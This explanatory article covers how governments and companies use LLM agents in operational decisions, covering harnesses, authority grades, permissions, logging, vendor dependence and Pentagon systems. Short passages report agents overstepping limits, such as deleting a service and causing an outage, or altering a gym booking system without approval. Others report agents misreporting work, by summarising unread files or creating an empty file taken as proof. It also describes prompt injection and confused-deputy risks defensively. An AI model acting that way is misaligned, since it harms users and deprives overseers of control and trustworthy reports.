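# LLM agents in operational decisions of governments and companies: use, evaluation, governance and vendor dependence

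## What is an LLM agent, and what is an operational decision?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, using software tools to look things up and to change things outside itself. Government bodies and companies have begun to use such agents in operational decisions, which are the recurring decisions of running an organisation, such as whether to pay a claim or how much stock to buy. The subject draws on computer science and public administration, where scholars have argued for decades about how much choice the people and machines that handle individual cases should have. It is also a commercial subject, because the model usually comes from an outside company, which can change it or restrict its use.

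### The loop and the harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It can write a plausible answer to a question about a family's right to child benefit, but it cannot by itself open the family's file or issue a payment. Those abilities come from the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the cycle that the harness makes possible, in which the system plans how to make progress, acts with one of the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats.

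Suppose the task is to prepare a decision on a benefit claim. The harness sends the model its instructions, the claim form and a list of tools. The model replies in an agreed format, naming a tool and what to look up, such as the civil register and the child's number. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. If the register shows a birth abroad, the model may then request the family's residence record. The cycle continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or the harness reaches its step limit. Nobody had to specify in advance that a foreign birth leads to a search of residence records. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run loops, as Reid and colleagues point out, but a language model can take on a much wider range of tasks.

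The harness does more than pass messages. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists among the harness's parts a memory that lasts across sessions, a component that selects which part of a growing history goes back to the model, a verifier that checks whether the task is done, a log of events, and ordinary code for steps too sensitive to leave to the model. The harness also includes permissions, such as requiring a person's approval for certain commands (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). Usage of the term is still settling, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges. Reid and colleagues, for instance, use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer around the model, which conveniently gives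 one name to everything an organisation can change without changing the model.

Such changes can matter a good deal. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that kept making mistakes with file locations after moving to another folder. Anthropic's engineers changed the agent's tool to accept only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped, although the model stayed the same. Saying that a department "uses Claude" therefore describes only part of its system.

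### Chatbots, workflows and agents

A chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. That advice could do harm only if an employer followed it, whereas an agent with access to the payroll could have made the deduction itself.

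A fixed workflow lies between the two. A programmer sets the order of steps and uses a model for some of them. A claims workflow might use a model to read figures off a form, then ordinary code to compare them with the income limit, then the model again to draft a letter. The model can get its own steps wrong, but it cannot add a step or pick a different tool. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which the model directs the process and its own use of tools. It recommends the simplest design that will do the job, and considers workflows more predictable for well-defined tasks.

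Product names do not reliably indicate which of these an organisation has bought. Some of Anthropic's customers use "agent" for a fixed workflow, while *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) uses "agentic AI" to mean several agents that work together. It is more useful to ask whether a person, a program written in advance, or the model's output determines the next step.

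### Operational decisions

An operational decision is one that an organisation makes repeatedly in the course of its work, unlike a decision about its policy or strategy. For example, after a parliament sets the rate of child benefit, an agency makes operational decisions about whether each family receives it.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Dutch agency does this. The municipality registers a birth, and the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. A computer then decides most cases (77% in 2014). Civil servants decide the rest, which are cases the system has flagged for possible fraud and international cases for which the database lacks the necessary facts. The system ran on conventional code, without a language model. The scheme had just under two million claimants, so even a rare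 type of error could affect many families.

A shop's stock order is a comparable decision in a company. If a shop sells 20 bags of dog food a day, waits five days for a delivery and wants 30 bags in reserve, it should reorder when stock falls to 130 bags (20 × 5 + 30). A spreadsheet can calculate this. The decision requires judgement when a promotion starts next week, or when the usual supplier has missed its last two deliveries and a rival offers a lower price but requires a larger minimum order. Unlike the formula, an agent could read the supplier's emails and the promotion calendar before choosing a quantity.

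### How a supporting agent already decides

Organisations often introduce an agent as support, with an official or manager still in charge of the decision. Even when that is accurate, the software can do much of the deciding. For example, an agent that condenses sixty pages of medical letters in a disability claim to one page has to leave almost everything out. If it omits the letter in which a specialist contradicts the family doctor, the official decides the claim without seeing that the doctors disagree. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, call such choices about what to include and how to present it "discretionary micro-decisions".

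Ranking has a similar effect. If staff have time to investigate only fifty of a thousand claims, an agent that ranks the claims by fraud risk largely determines who is investigated, whatever the staff then conclude. Zouridis and colleagues observed this with older software in the Dutch tax administration, where officials still assessed small and medium-sized businesses but an algorithm chose which ones they saw. A drafted recommendation influences decisions more directly, because approving a draft takes less time than rewriting it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that employees under work pressure may come to treat recommendations and rankings as decisions.

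Junior clerks have always summarised files for their superiors without being called decision-makers, and LLM agents may well write better summaries. But the superior could at least assume that the clerk had opened the file. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten language models on simulated public-service records. When told to write a short summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86% of runs but read the substantive records in only half. Many of the models were small, and none was among the strongest of late 2026, so the result doesn't show how often current top systems would fail in this way. The failure is still worrying because the person who receives such a summary may have no way to notice it.

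### Discretion, from the counter to the code

Discretion is the room for choice that rules and instructions leave to whoever handles a case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made it a central topic of public administration in 1980 with a study of "street-level bureaucrats", the welfare workers, police officers and others who deal with citizens face to face. Because their rules never fit every case and their time is always short, these officials develop routines and rules of thumb. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*).

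Bovens and Zouridis describe what happened to this power in the Dutch student grants office. Officials there once knew many applicants personally and estimated the income of parents who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. A woman might receive less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs started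 to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the successive forms of organisation street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

The choices had moved to the people who designed the system. A software designer or a lawyer on the design team, who never met a student, now decided how to define a vague legal term. For example, the office's software applied a reading of the rule on travel expenses that an administrative court did not accept. Zouridis and colleagues later counted data analysts among the people who now had discretion, because the analysts' patterns and risk profiles influence which cases get attention.

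This was in many ways an improvement, because a program does not take account of details such as who came by car. But it handled unusual cases worse. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. The automated system that followed could not consider such an argument. Bovens and Zouridis confined their account to large "decision-making factories" with detailed legal rules, and made no prediction for teaching or nursing. Zouridis and colleagues, however, cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff still had some discretion, though it was less visible.

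LLM agents complicate this history because they bring back choice in individual cases and place it in the software. For example, a student's grant could depend on whether the parents were "unwilling to pay". The designer of a conventional system must turn that phrase into a definite test, whereas the designer of an agent can leave it in the instructions and the model will apply some interpretation of it to each file. As Kozachek and Srivastava observe, the agent faces the same cases that the rules leave open as Lipsky's caseworker did, but without the caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge. The agent has discretion in the sense that its instructions permit more than one outcome and the model's output determines which one occurs, which doesn't imply that the agent has intentions.

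An agent could take account of the missing road sign. It might also handle laws that list interests to weigh, which Bovens and Zouridis thought much harder to automate than laws in if/then form. But nobody can inspect the agent's test for "unwilling to pay" in advance, because no written test exists. (The older systems could be hard to inspect too, since Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in two of them "virtually untraceable".) Small changes in wording can alter a model's output, so two similar families may get different answers, though that was also true of the officials with their views on sewing. A model will readily give a reason for its recommendation, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution in their typology that this may not be the real basis of the output. Some of the discretion has also moved from the organisation to the vendor, whose training of the model influences how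 it interprets a vague phrase.

### Four grades of authority

How much the agent's discretion matters depends on what the agent may do with the result.

| Grade | Who does what | Benefit claim | Stock order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent recommends; a person decides and acts | An official reads the recommendation and enters the award | A buyer reads the suggested quantity and places the order |
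| Act after approval | The agent prepares an action; a person must approve it before it takes effect | An official releases the payment | A buyer confirms the order |
| Act under watch | The agent acts; a person watches and can intervene | An official follows payments as they go out and can stop them | A manager follows orders through the day and can halt them |
| Act alone | The agent acts; any check comes afterwards | Auditors sample past awards | The company reviews its spending each month |

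"Human in the loop" usually means that an agent acts only after a person approves, and "human on the loop" means that it acts while a person watches. Official definitions differ slightly. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, part of an Australian government standard, requires the human in the loop to review inputs as well as outputs and to make the final decision, so approving a finished draft is not enough. The agency's *Background* to the same standard specifies prior approval for sensitive actions such as payments and entitlements. In military usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), "on the loop" means that operators can monitor a weapon's engagement of a target and halt it. Neither term guarantees that the person can catch a bad decision.

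Scales of this kind predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These do not match the four grades exactly. For example, an "approver" hears from the agent only when the agent meets an obstacle or a consequential step, and otherwise the agent works by itself. Their most useful point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An organisation can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task.

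One agent can therefore hold different grades for different actions. It might search files on its own, send reminders under supervision and make payments only after approval. But the software has to enforce these grades. The Canadian guide describes a service agent that was meant only to draft replies and route cases. Certain reply and routing actions automatically closed the ticket in the ticketing system, so the agent was ending cases that nobody had reviewed. The guide recommends a short list of allowed actions, which the harness can enforce regardless of the model's output.

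### What public bodies owe

A company bears the loss from a bad stock order and can judge for itself how much checking an order deserves. When a public agency wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant loses out and cannot take the claim to a competing agency. Partly for this reason, public bodies in most democracies must give reasons for consequential decisions and treat like cases alike. In the Dutch system, as Bovens and Zouridis describe it, a decision must rest on law, and the citizen can object to the agency and then appeal to an administrative court, where no lawyer is required. These duties also apply when an agent only supports the official who decides. An official who has read only the agent's summary can explain the decision from that summary, but may be unable to tell the claimant why a letter it left out made no difference.

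A wholesaler who loses an order to a rival can seldom demand an explanation from the buyer, let alone a hearing. Companies do have duties under particular statutes and contracts, for example under employment and discrimination law when they use software to allocate shifts, but many everyday commercial decisions fall outside them.

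## How is an agent built into an organisation's work?

An organisation that gives part of its work to an agent has to connect the agent to the systems where the work happens and decide what it may do in each. An invented case shows most of these decisions. A woman who receives a housing allowance starts working more hours and reports the change on the benefits office's website, with a photograph of her new payslip. The allowance is at most €400 a month and falls by 40 cents for every euro of net monthly income above €1,200. On her old income of €1,300 she received €360.

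Official and business bodies differ on whether an agent should handle such a case. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, includes eligibility assessment and benefit calculation among the workflows it considers for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security guidance written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A file on someone's income and household is sensitive, so this case falls outside that limit. The office in this example uses an agent anyway, but an official must approve any change to the record.

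### One report of changed income

| Step | What the agent reads | Tool it calls | Permission it needs | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Online form, payslip | Document reader | Read this submission | Copies of both, figures extracted |
| Retrieve the file | Current award, household, past income | Case-file search | Read this claimant's file | Records opened, with their versions |
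| Check the rules | Regulations, office guidance | Rule library | Read the library | Passages found, dates in force |
| Calculate | Income, start date, rates | Calculator in ordinary code | Run it, but not edit the rates | Inputs, result, program version |
| Draft a letter | Result, letter template | Letter editor | Create a draft, but not send it | The draft and later edits |
| Change the record | The approved proposal | Record update | Write to the income and award fields | Old and new values, approver, time |

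The payslip shows net pay of €1,550. The agent enters this as monthly income, the calculator returns an allowance of €260, and the letter explains the reduction clearly. But the employer pays every four weeks, which makes thirteen payments a year. The monthly income is therefore about €1,679 (1,550 × 13 ÷ 12), and the allowance should be about €208. The office will overpay by about €52 a month until somebody notices, and may then ask for the money back. Using ordinary code for the calculation prevents arithmetic errors but does not detect a wrong input. The calculator could, however, require the agent to enter the pay period as well.

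The other steps can also fail. A search by name may open the file of another claimant with the same name, so the harness should supply the claim number from the woman's login. The rule search may find the general rule but miss an exception, or return expired guidance. The letter may state the right amount but leave out the appeal deadline, which is a good reason to keep the paragraph on appeals fixed in the template. If the connection drops just after the record changes, the agent may repeat the step and register the same debt twice. Engineers prevent this by giving each change a unique number, so that the record system ignores a second copy.

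Documents from outside can also contain text written to manipulate the model. The model receives both the office's instructions and the claimant's documents as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends filtering such input, but expects this to reduce the risk only partly. It is safer to assume that some manipulation will succeed and to limit its effects. The office could have a separate component read the documents, one that cannot change anything. A false figure could still get through, but the component could not carry out an instruction to alter the record.

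### Permissions and identity

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its authority. Authority means the actions the agent is permitted to take, which range from read-only access to full administrative control. The benefits agent could be free to plan its own searches but unable to change any field. Read access needs limits too, because an agent that can open every file can put one family's details in another family's letter. The usual principle is "least privilege", which here means giving the agent access only to the current claimant's file, only for the current task, and only until that task ends.

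The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it log in with a clerk's account. The record system will then attribute the agent's changes to the clerk, and the agent can open everything the clerk can. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 framework for the Australian industry department, advise against borrowed and shared accounts for this reason. They recommend a separate identity for each running agent, linked to a named person accountable for it.

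A separate identity creates a different problem, because an agent that serves the whole office may have wider rights than most of the people who use it. If only a few officials may see the addresses of claimants who have fled a violent partner, a clerk without that right could ask the agent for them. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy". In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, although the insider has no right to delete them. The tools should therefore check both the agent's and the requester's identity at every call, and allow only what both may do.

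### Limits, approval and reversal

Permissions determine which actions the agent can take, and limits restrict their size and number. The office might cap the debt that the agent can propose at €500 and the records it can change at 100 an hour. The hourly cap matters because an agent that misreads one four-weekly payslip will probably misread many others in the same way. Like the grades of authority, these limits should be enforced by the software and not only stated in the prompt.

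The Australian Signals Directorate insists that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. In the allowance case, the natural place for approval is just before the record changes, because every earlier step is a search or a draft. Each approval takes staff time, so the office will probably not want one at every step. The official should see the payslip next to the proposed figure, because the proposal alone would not show the four-week period.

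Some actions are easy to reverse. An official can delete a draft, or restore a changed field if the system keeps the old value. But nobody can recall a posted letter, and correcting the record in May does not help a tenant who could not pay the rent in April. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a small case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. An office can make some actions reversible for a while by delaying them. If it holds letters and payment changes until the next morning, for example, staff have until then to cancel them.

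Stopping an agent mid-task is difficult, partly because it can leave work half finished. If an official halts an agent after it has cut someone's payment in the record but before the letter goes out, the payment drops without explanation. The harness therefore has to complete or undo the current step, record the task's progress and pass the case to a person. Withdrawing the agent's permissions must also take effect at once, which it will not if the software checks them only at the start of the task. Some agents can start helper agents, which may keep running after the first agent stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop signal reach every helper, and that helpers expire after a set time in case it does not.

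### Reconstructing a decision

If the woman objects six months later, the office will need the documents as they were, the versions of the model, instructions and rules used, every tool call with its result, and a copy of what the official saw before approving. A reviewer could then find the point at which €1,550 entered the calculation as a monthly figure. The office cannot find this out by running the case again, because an agent may act differently on an identical prompt and the vendor may have replaced the model since.

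A log of the files an agent opened and the numbers it sent to the calculator is better evidence of how it reached its output than any reasoning the model wrote down, which may not be the real basis. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to review any request to delete part of it. The directorate also concedes that full agent logs are long and repetitive, which makes the relevant line hard to find.

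### When several agents share the work

The office could divide the case among three agents, one to read documents, one to apply the rules and one to write letters. This helps with permissions, since the agent that reads outside documents needs no access to the record. But each handoff can lose information. If the first agent writes "she now earns €1,550", the second doesn't receive the fact that this pay covers four weeks. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. Their main remedy is a structured handoff, in which the receiving agent gets a form with fixed fields (amount, net or gross, pay period, start date) and stops if one is empty. The form doesn't prevent the first agent from entering the wrong pay period, such as "monthly".

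Having a second agent check the first gives less protection than it appears to. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors can also become more credible as they spread. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit project AI Digest. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error. Labelling each shared file with its origin would have made the mistake easier to spot.

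Responsibility is also harder to trace. The logs may be incomplete, or complete but too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step. Sometimes no such step exists, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to particular roles before anything goes wrong.

### When the other agent belongs to someone else

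The framework sorts systems by how much governance their agents share. Within one organisation, a single authority can set every rule. When several organisations work under an agreement, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, there may be no shared rules.

Suppose the benefits agent asks an agent at the employer's payroll company to confirm the woman's income. One agent may use "income" for net pay and the other for gross pay, and both will process the number without an error message. Technical standards do not prevent this mismatch. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025, lets agents from different suppliers find each other and exchange tasks, but the World Economic Forum cautions that compatibility does not guarantee coordination. The two organisations have to agree on what the terms mean, and preferably test their agents together. They also need logs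 that can be joined, and each organisation has to sign the record of its own agent's actions.

Mistakes are harder to reverse across this boundary. In one of the framework's invented examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only on the first day and closes the deal above the new limit. The seller now has a contract, and the buyer must go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking again just before committing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the buyer cancel. Sharing personal data is even harder to reverse, because the benefits office cannot make the payroll company's agent delete what it has received.

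An office may deal with outside agents without having planned to. The woman might use her own AI assistant to fill in the form, and the office would not know how that assistant works or whether someone has tampered with it. Reid and colleagues recommend treating such outside agents as potentially hostile and restricting the office's agent to a narrow set of actions. Much of this advice prepares for problems that are still uncommon, since the businesses they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. The framework leaves organisations to choose their own controls by weighing the cost of each against the possible harm.

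### How the work becomes fitted to one model

After some months, the office will have adjusted many details to the model it uses. The prompt may contain a sentence about four-weekly pay because this model kept missing it, and the harness may retry a failed search twice because that is usually enough. These adjustments improve the system, but they may be useless or harmful with a different model, and nobody will have kept a list of them. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper on building harnesses, observes that prompts, tool connections, retry rules and memory often share the same code, so a change to one can silently break another.

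Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, measured how much the pairing of model and harness matters. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra 31 in the OpenHands harness. In another harness, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. Simple harness settings are part of the explanation. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT set its own limits on most of its commands. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, and 48 of the 55 runs it stopped for this reason were by one model, Kimi K3. A vendor's own harness was not always the best choice for its model. These were computing tasks, and the differences in casework could be larger or smaller.

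A harness can also work less well with a new version of the same model. In *JoMoHa* (2026), where researchers trained a model and its harness together on simulated household tasks, a harness lowered one version's success rate by 4 percentage points compared with running without it. The same harness, unchanged, lowered the next version's rate by 17 points. But *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that, on seven business tasks, a stronger model performed well with a harness developed for a weaker one.

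The evidence on prompts is similarly mixed. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average when used with other models in a language-reasoning test. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved the second model's results on chess puzzles and 16 made them worse. An office therefore could not predict from these studies whether its own prompt would still work after a change of model, and would have to test it.

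*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of model at the software company Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be withdrawn, as happens to the company's models roughly every twelve months. Two possible replacements were ruled out immediately because they could not consistently produce the format that the surrounding software required. A third had the same problem until the engineers added examples to the prompt. The old prompt otherwise worked surprisingly well with new models, and adapting it for one of them brought no clear improvement. This is encouraging, although a service that only answers questions has fewer connections to adjust than an agent that changes records.

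Tool connections have become easier to move between models since late 2024, when Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link models to databases and other software. The World Economic Forum notes that tools built into one vendor's product can still tie a system to that vendor. Even with a common protocol, a different model may interpret a tool's description differently and call the tool at the wrong moment.

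Test sets also become fitted to the model in use, because organisations build them from past failures. Verint's style test searched for phrases such as "according to", which earlier versions of the service had overused. The benefits office's test cases would include many four-weekly payslips. A new model could pass all of them and still make a mistake the old one never made, such as counting a lodger as a member of the household.

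Staff adapt in much the same way. An official who has approved several hundred proposals learns to check the pay period first and skim the rest. A new model may always get the pay period right but sometimes get the household size wrong, and the official will still check the pay period and skim the household size.

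## Where do governments and companies use agents today?

In press reports, "adoption" can mean that an organisation has only announced an agent, that a few staff are trying one, or that thousands of people use one every day. Adoption figures are also hard to compare, since one official may count everyone who has ever logged in and another may count the agents that staff have built. Both problems arise at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), whose officials have given many figures for two large systems. The first, GenAI.mil, is a general assistant for office work. The second, the Maven Smart System, is a command system that combines intelligence, targeting and, increasingly, supply data.

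### Who uses GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI portal, to its roughly three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The portal first offered Google's Gemini models and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It handles unclassified work, including sensitive non-public material.

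About 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil opened. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, reported in *Gemini for Government* that it had a million users after little more than a month. An official put the number at 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reported over 1.6 million in June (CDAO, 2026).

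These totals include people who tried the platform once, so the number of regular users is more useful. In September, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quoted James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who put the total at 1.7 million and estimated that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. That is about one in six of the workforce.

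Other figures from the same months conflict with Mazol's. Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, appeared within two days of Mazol's speech, but its weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total for all users to date. Mazol's number may have been out of date, or the two officials may have counted different things. *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, gives a figure of "1.7 million daily users", more than three times Mazol's estimate of near-daily use. Mazol's figures are safer to use because they separate regular users from the rest.

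Some of this use is also compulsory in practice. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff could not bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The user count therefore shows that the platform is widely used, but is weaker evidence that people find it useful. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that the quality of the resulting work was still unclear.

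### What a "custom agent" can do

In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to the platform. Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an assistant for it, so they don't need to program. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised agents that would carry out multi-step tasks, write after-action reports and analyse financial data. Kelly gave more modest examples, such as drafting award nominations or breaking a project into a checklist.

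Staff built these agents quickly. By mid-April they had made over 103,000, according to an unnamed official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In its June announcement, the CDAO put the number at "hundreds of thousands". The highest figure, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, another page that Google sponsored. That figure is plausible given the earlier growth, but Google has a commercial interest in it because it sells the tool.

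The number of agents built indicates little about how much work they do. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense also said there had been 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions in a week, many of the others must have had very few. People were then running about 180,000 sessions a week, roughly one for every seven people on the platform. The average since launch was above 200,000 a week, so some of the early use was probably out of curiosity.

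The most detailed account of what the platform's agents can do is *Improved but incomplete*, a DefenseScoop review by Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schaeffer set up an agent that summarised news about personnel recovery every morning. The agent could not email the summary to anyone, even Schaeffer. It could draw on public sources and uploaded files, but could not open the office's email or shared document store. It kept no memory between sessions. Schaeffer described the platform as largely a tool for building customisable chatbots.

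*Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* (Highland) describes an Air Force workshop where instructors showed staff how to build an agent that answers questions from a single document, such as the rules on uniforms. Two squadrons that now interpret a rule differently could then get the same answer, though it would be wrong for both if the agent misread the rule. The instructors told staff to check the output and said that commanders keep the authority to decide.

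The agents may since have gained better access to data. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a set of slides by a Pentagon standards official, describes agents that can query the War Data Platform, a central store of logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. Each agent has only its user's access rights, which is the protection against a "confused deputy" described earlier. In the main example, which Olness labels "visionary", an agent reads a contractor's test report, looks up how often the contractor's parts have failed, and writes a risk assessment for an official. The slides often mix existing features with hoped-for ones. According to the slides, users may not enter personal data, which would rule out casework like the housing allowance.

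In September, another official told Vincent, "I can't build agents," although a photograph with the same article shows sailors learning to build them in July. The official may have lacked access to the tool. But the official also wanted GenAI.mil to work inside an email inbox and connect to other software, and compared it unfavourably with using Claude at home. This suggests that the official meant agents that can act in other systems, while Google was counting customised assistants, so the two statements could both be true.

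Most of these assistants have the authority grade "advise", which means that they draft reports or answer questions and a person decides what to do with the output. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was still looking at how to fit agents into its workflows.

### Maven

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. The project's early software identified objects of interest. The current system covers much more of the work between detecting an object and attacking it. Palantir is its main software supplier. If a vehicle appears in drone video, for example, Maven can mark it, place it on a shared map with other intelligence, track it and recommend an available weapon. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that this has cut the time between detection and attack from hours to minutes or less.

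Commanders and their staff previously had to consult several systems for this information. Stanley said in a demonstration that Maven replaced "eight or nine" of them, and later said "six, eight, ten", according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Maven shows the separate data feeds on one screen, where users can identify a target, compare responses and follow the result without changing programs. One of the older systems is the Command Post Computing Environment, whose tasks Maven is meant to automate, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Combining systems saves time, but a fault in Maven, or a dispute with Palantir, would affect more of the work at once.

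The US military now uses Maven routinely. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study by the think tank CSIS, reports that the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Mazol gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon has also raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion, and in March its deputy secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal, continuing programme by the end of the fiscal year.

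It is much less clear how many of the 100,000 Maven users rely on a language model, because shared maps, data feeds and object recognition can all work without one. Maven does include language models, and its users now have ChatGPT and Grok after the Pentagon removed Claude. But the total number of users does not measure how many people use LLM agents.

Maven supports decisions such as which targets to strike and with what weapon. Officials describe it as a tool that helps commanders decide, so its grade is also "advise". Stanley credited it with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war, or about 340 a day. That figure does not show how many of the targets Maven proposed or how often commanders rejected its proposals, which would indicate how much the software decided.

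Maven is also spreading to more ordinary decisions. Stanley listed logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting, and said the war had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*). These uses seem to be at an earlier stage, since Stanley said later in September that the department was good at tactical uses of data but not yet at connecting its supply and procurement systems.

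Two other Pentagon projects are not yet in routine use. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). The CDAO has also started an "Agent Network" with US Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy the first targeting agents within a year. These agents could have far more authority than an assistant that drafts memos, but the plan to deploy them doesn't show what they will be allowed to do.

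Almost all of these figures come from officials who promote the systems, often speaking at industry conferences. Outsiders have few ways to check the figures. After the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, experts urged the office to publish as much as it had under its old name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### Civilian agencies

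Nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI in some form, according to *Governing with agentic AI*. That figure covers every kind of AI, so it does not show how many use agents. Officials from several governments wrote the article as part of a working group they formed to find out what governing with agents should look like in practice. They expect real benefits but think the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for controlling it.

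Of the civilian systems described earlier, the Dutch child benefit software decided most cases alone, while New York City's MyCity chatbot could only answer questions. The conventional software therefore had more authority than the language model, but two examples are too few to show whether this is typical of civilian agencies.

### Companies

In customer service, Verint's question-answering system, described in the previous section, only advises call-centre employees, who decide what to tell the customer. The company's engineers reported the system's number of chats per month, which measures how much it is used rather than how many people have access to it.

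Agents that maintain software can have more authority. Breaking Defense, citing the Financial Times, describes an agent called Kiro at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Without asking anyone, Kiro reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent evidently had permission to make a major change to a working system without a person's approval.

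The same article mentions an experiment in which an AI agent ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. The agent decided what to buy, a small version of the stock order in the first section, and bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". A company that depended on its stock would presumably limit the agent's spending.

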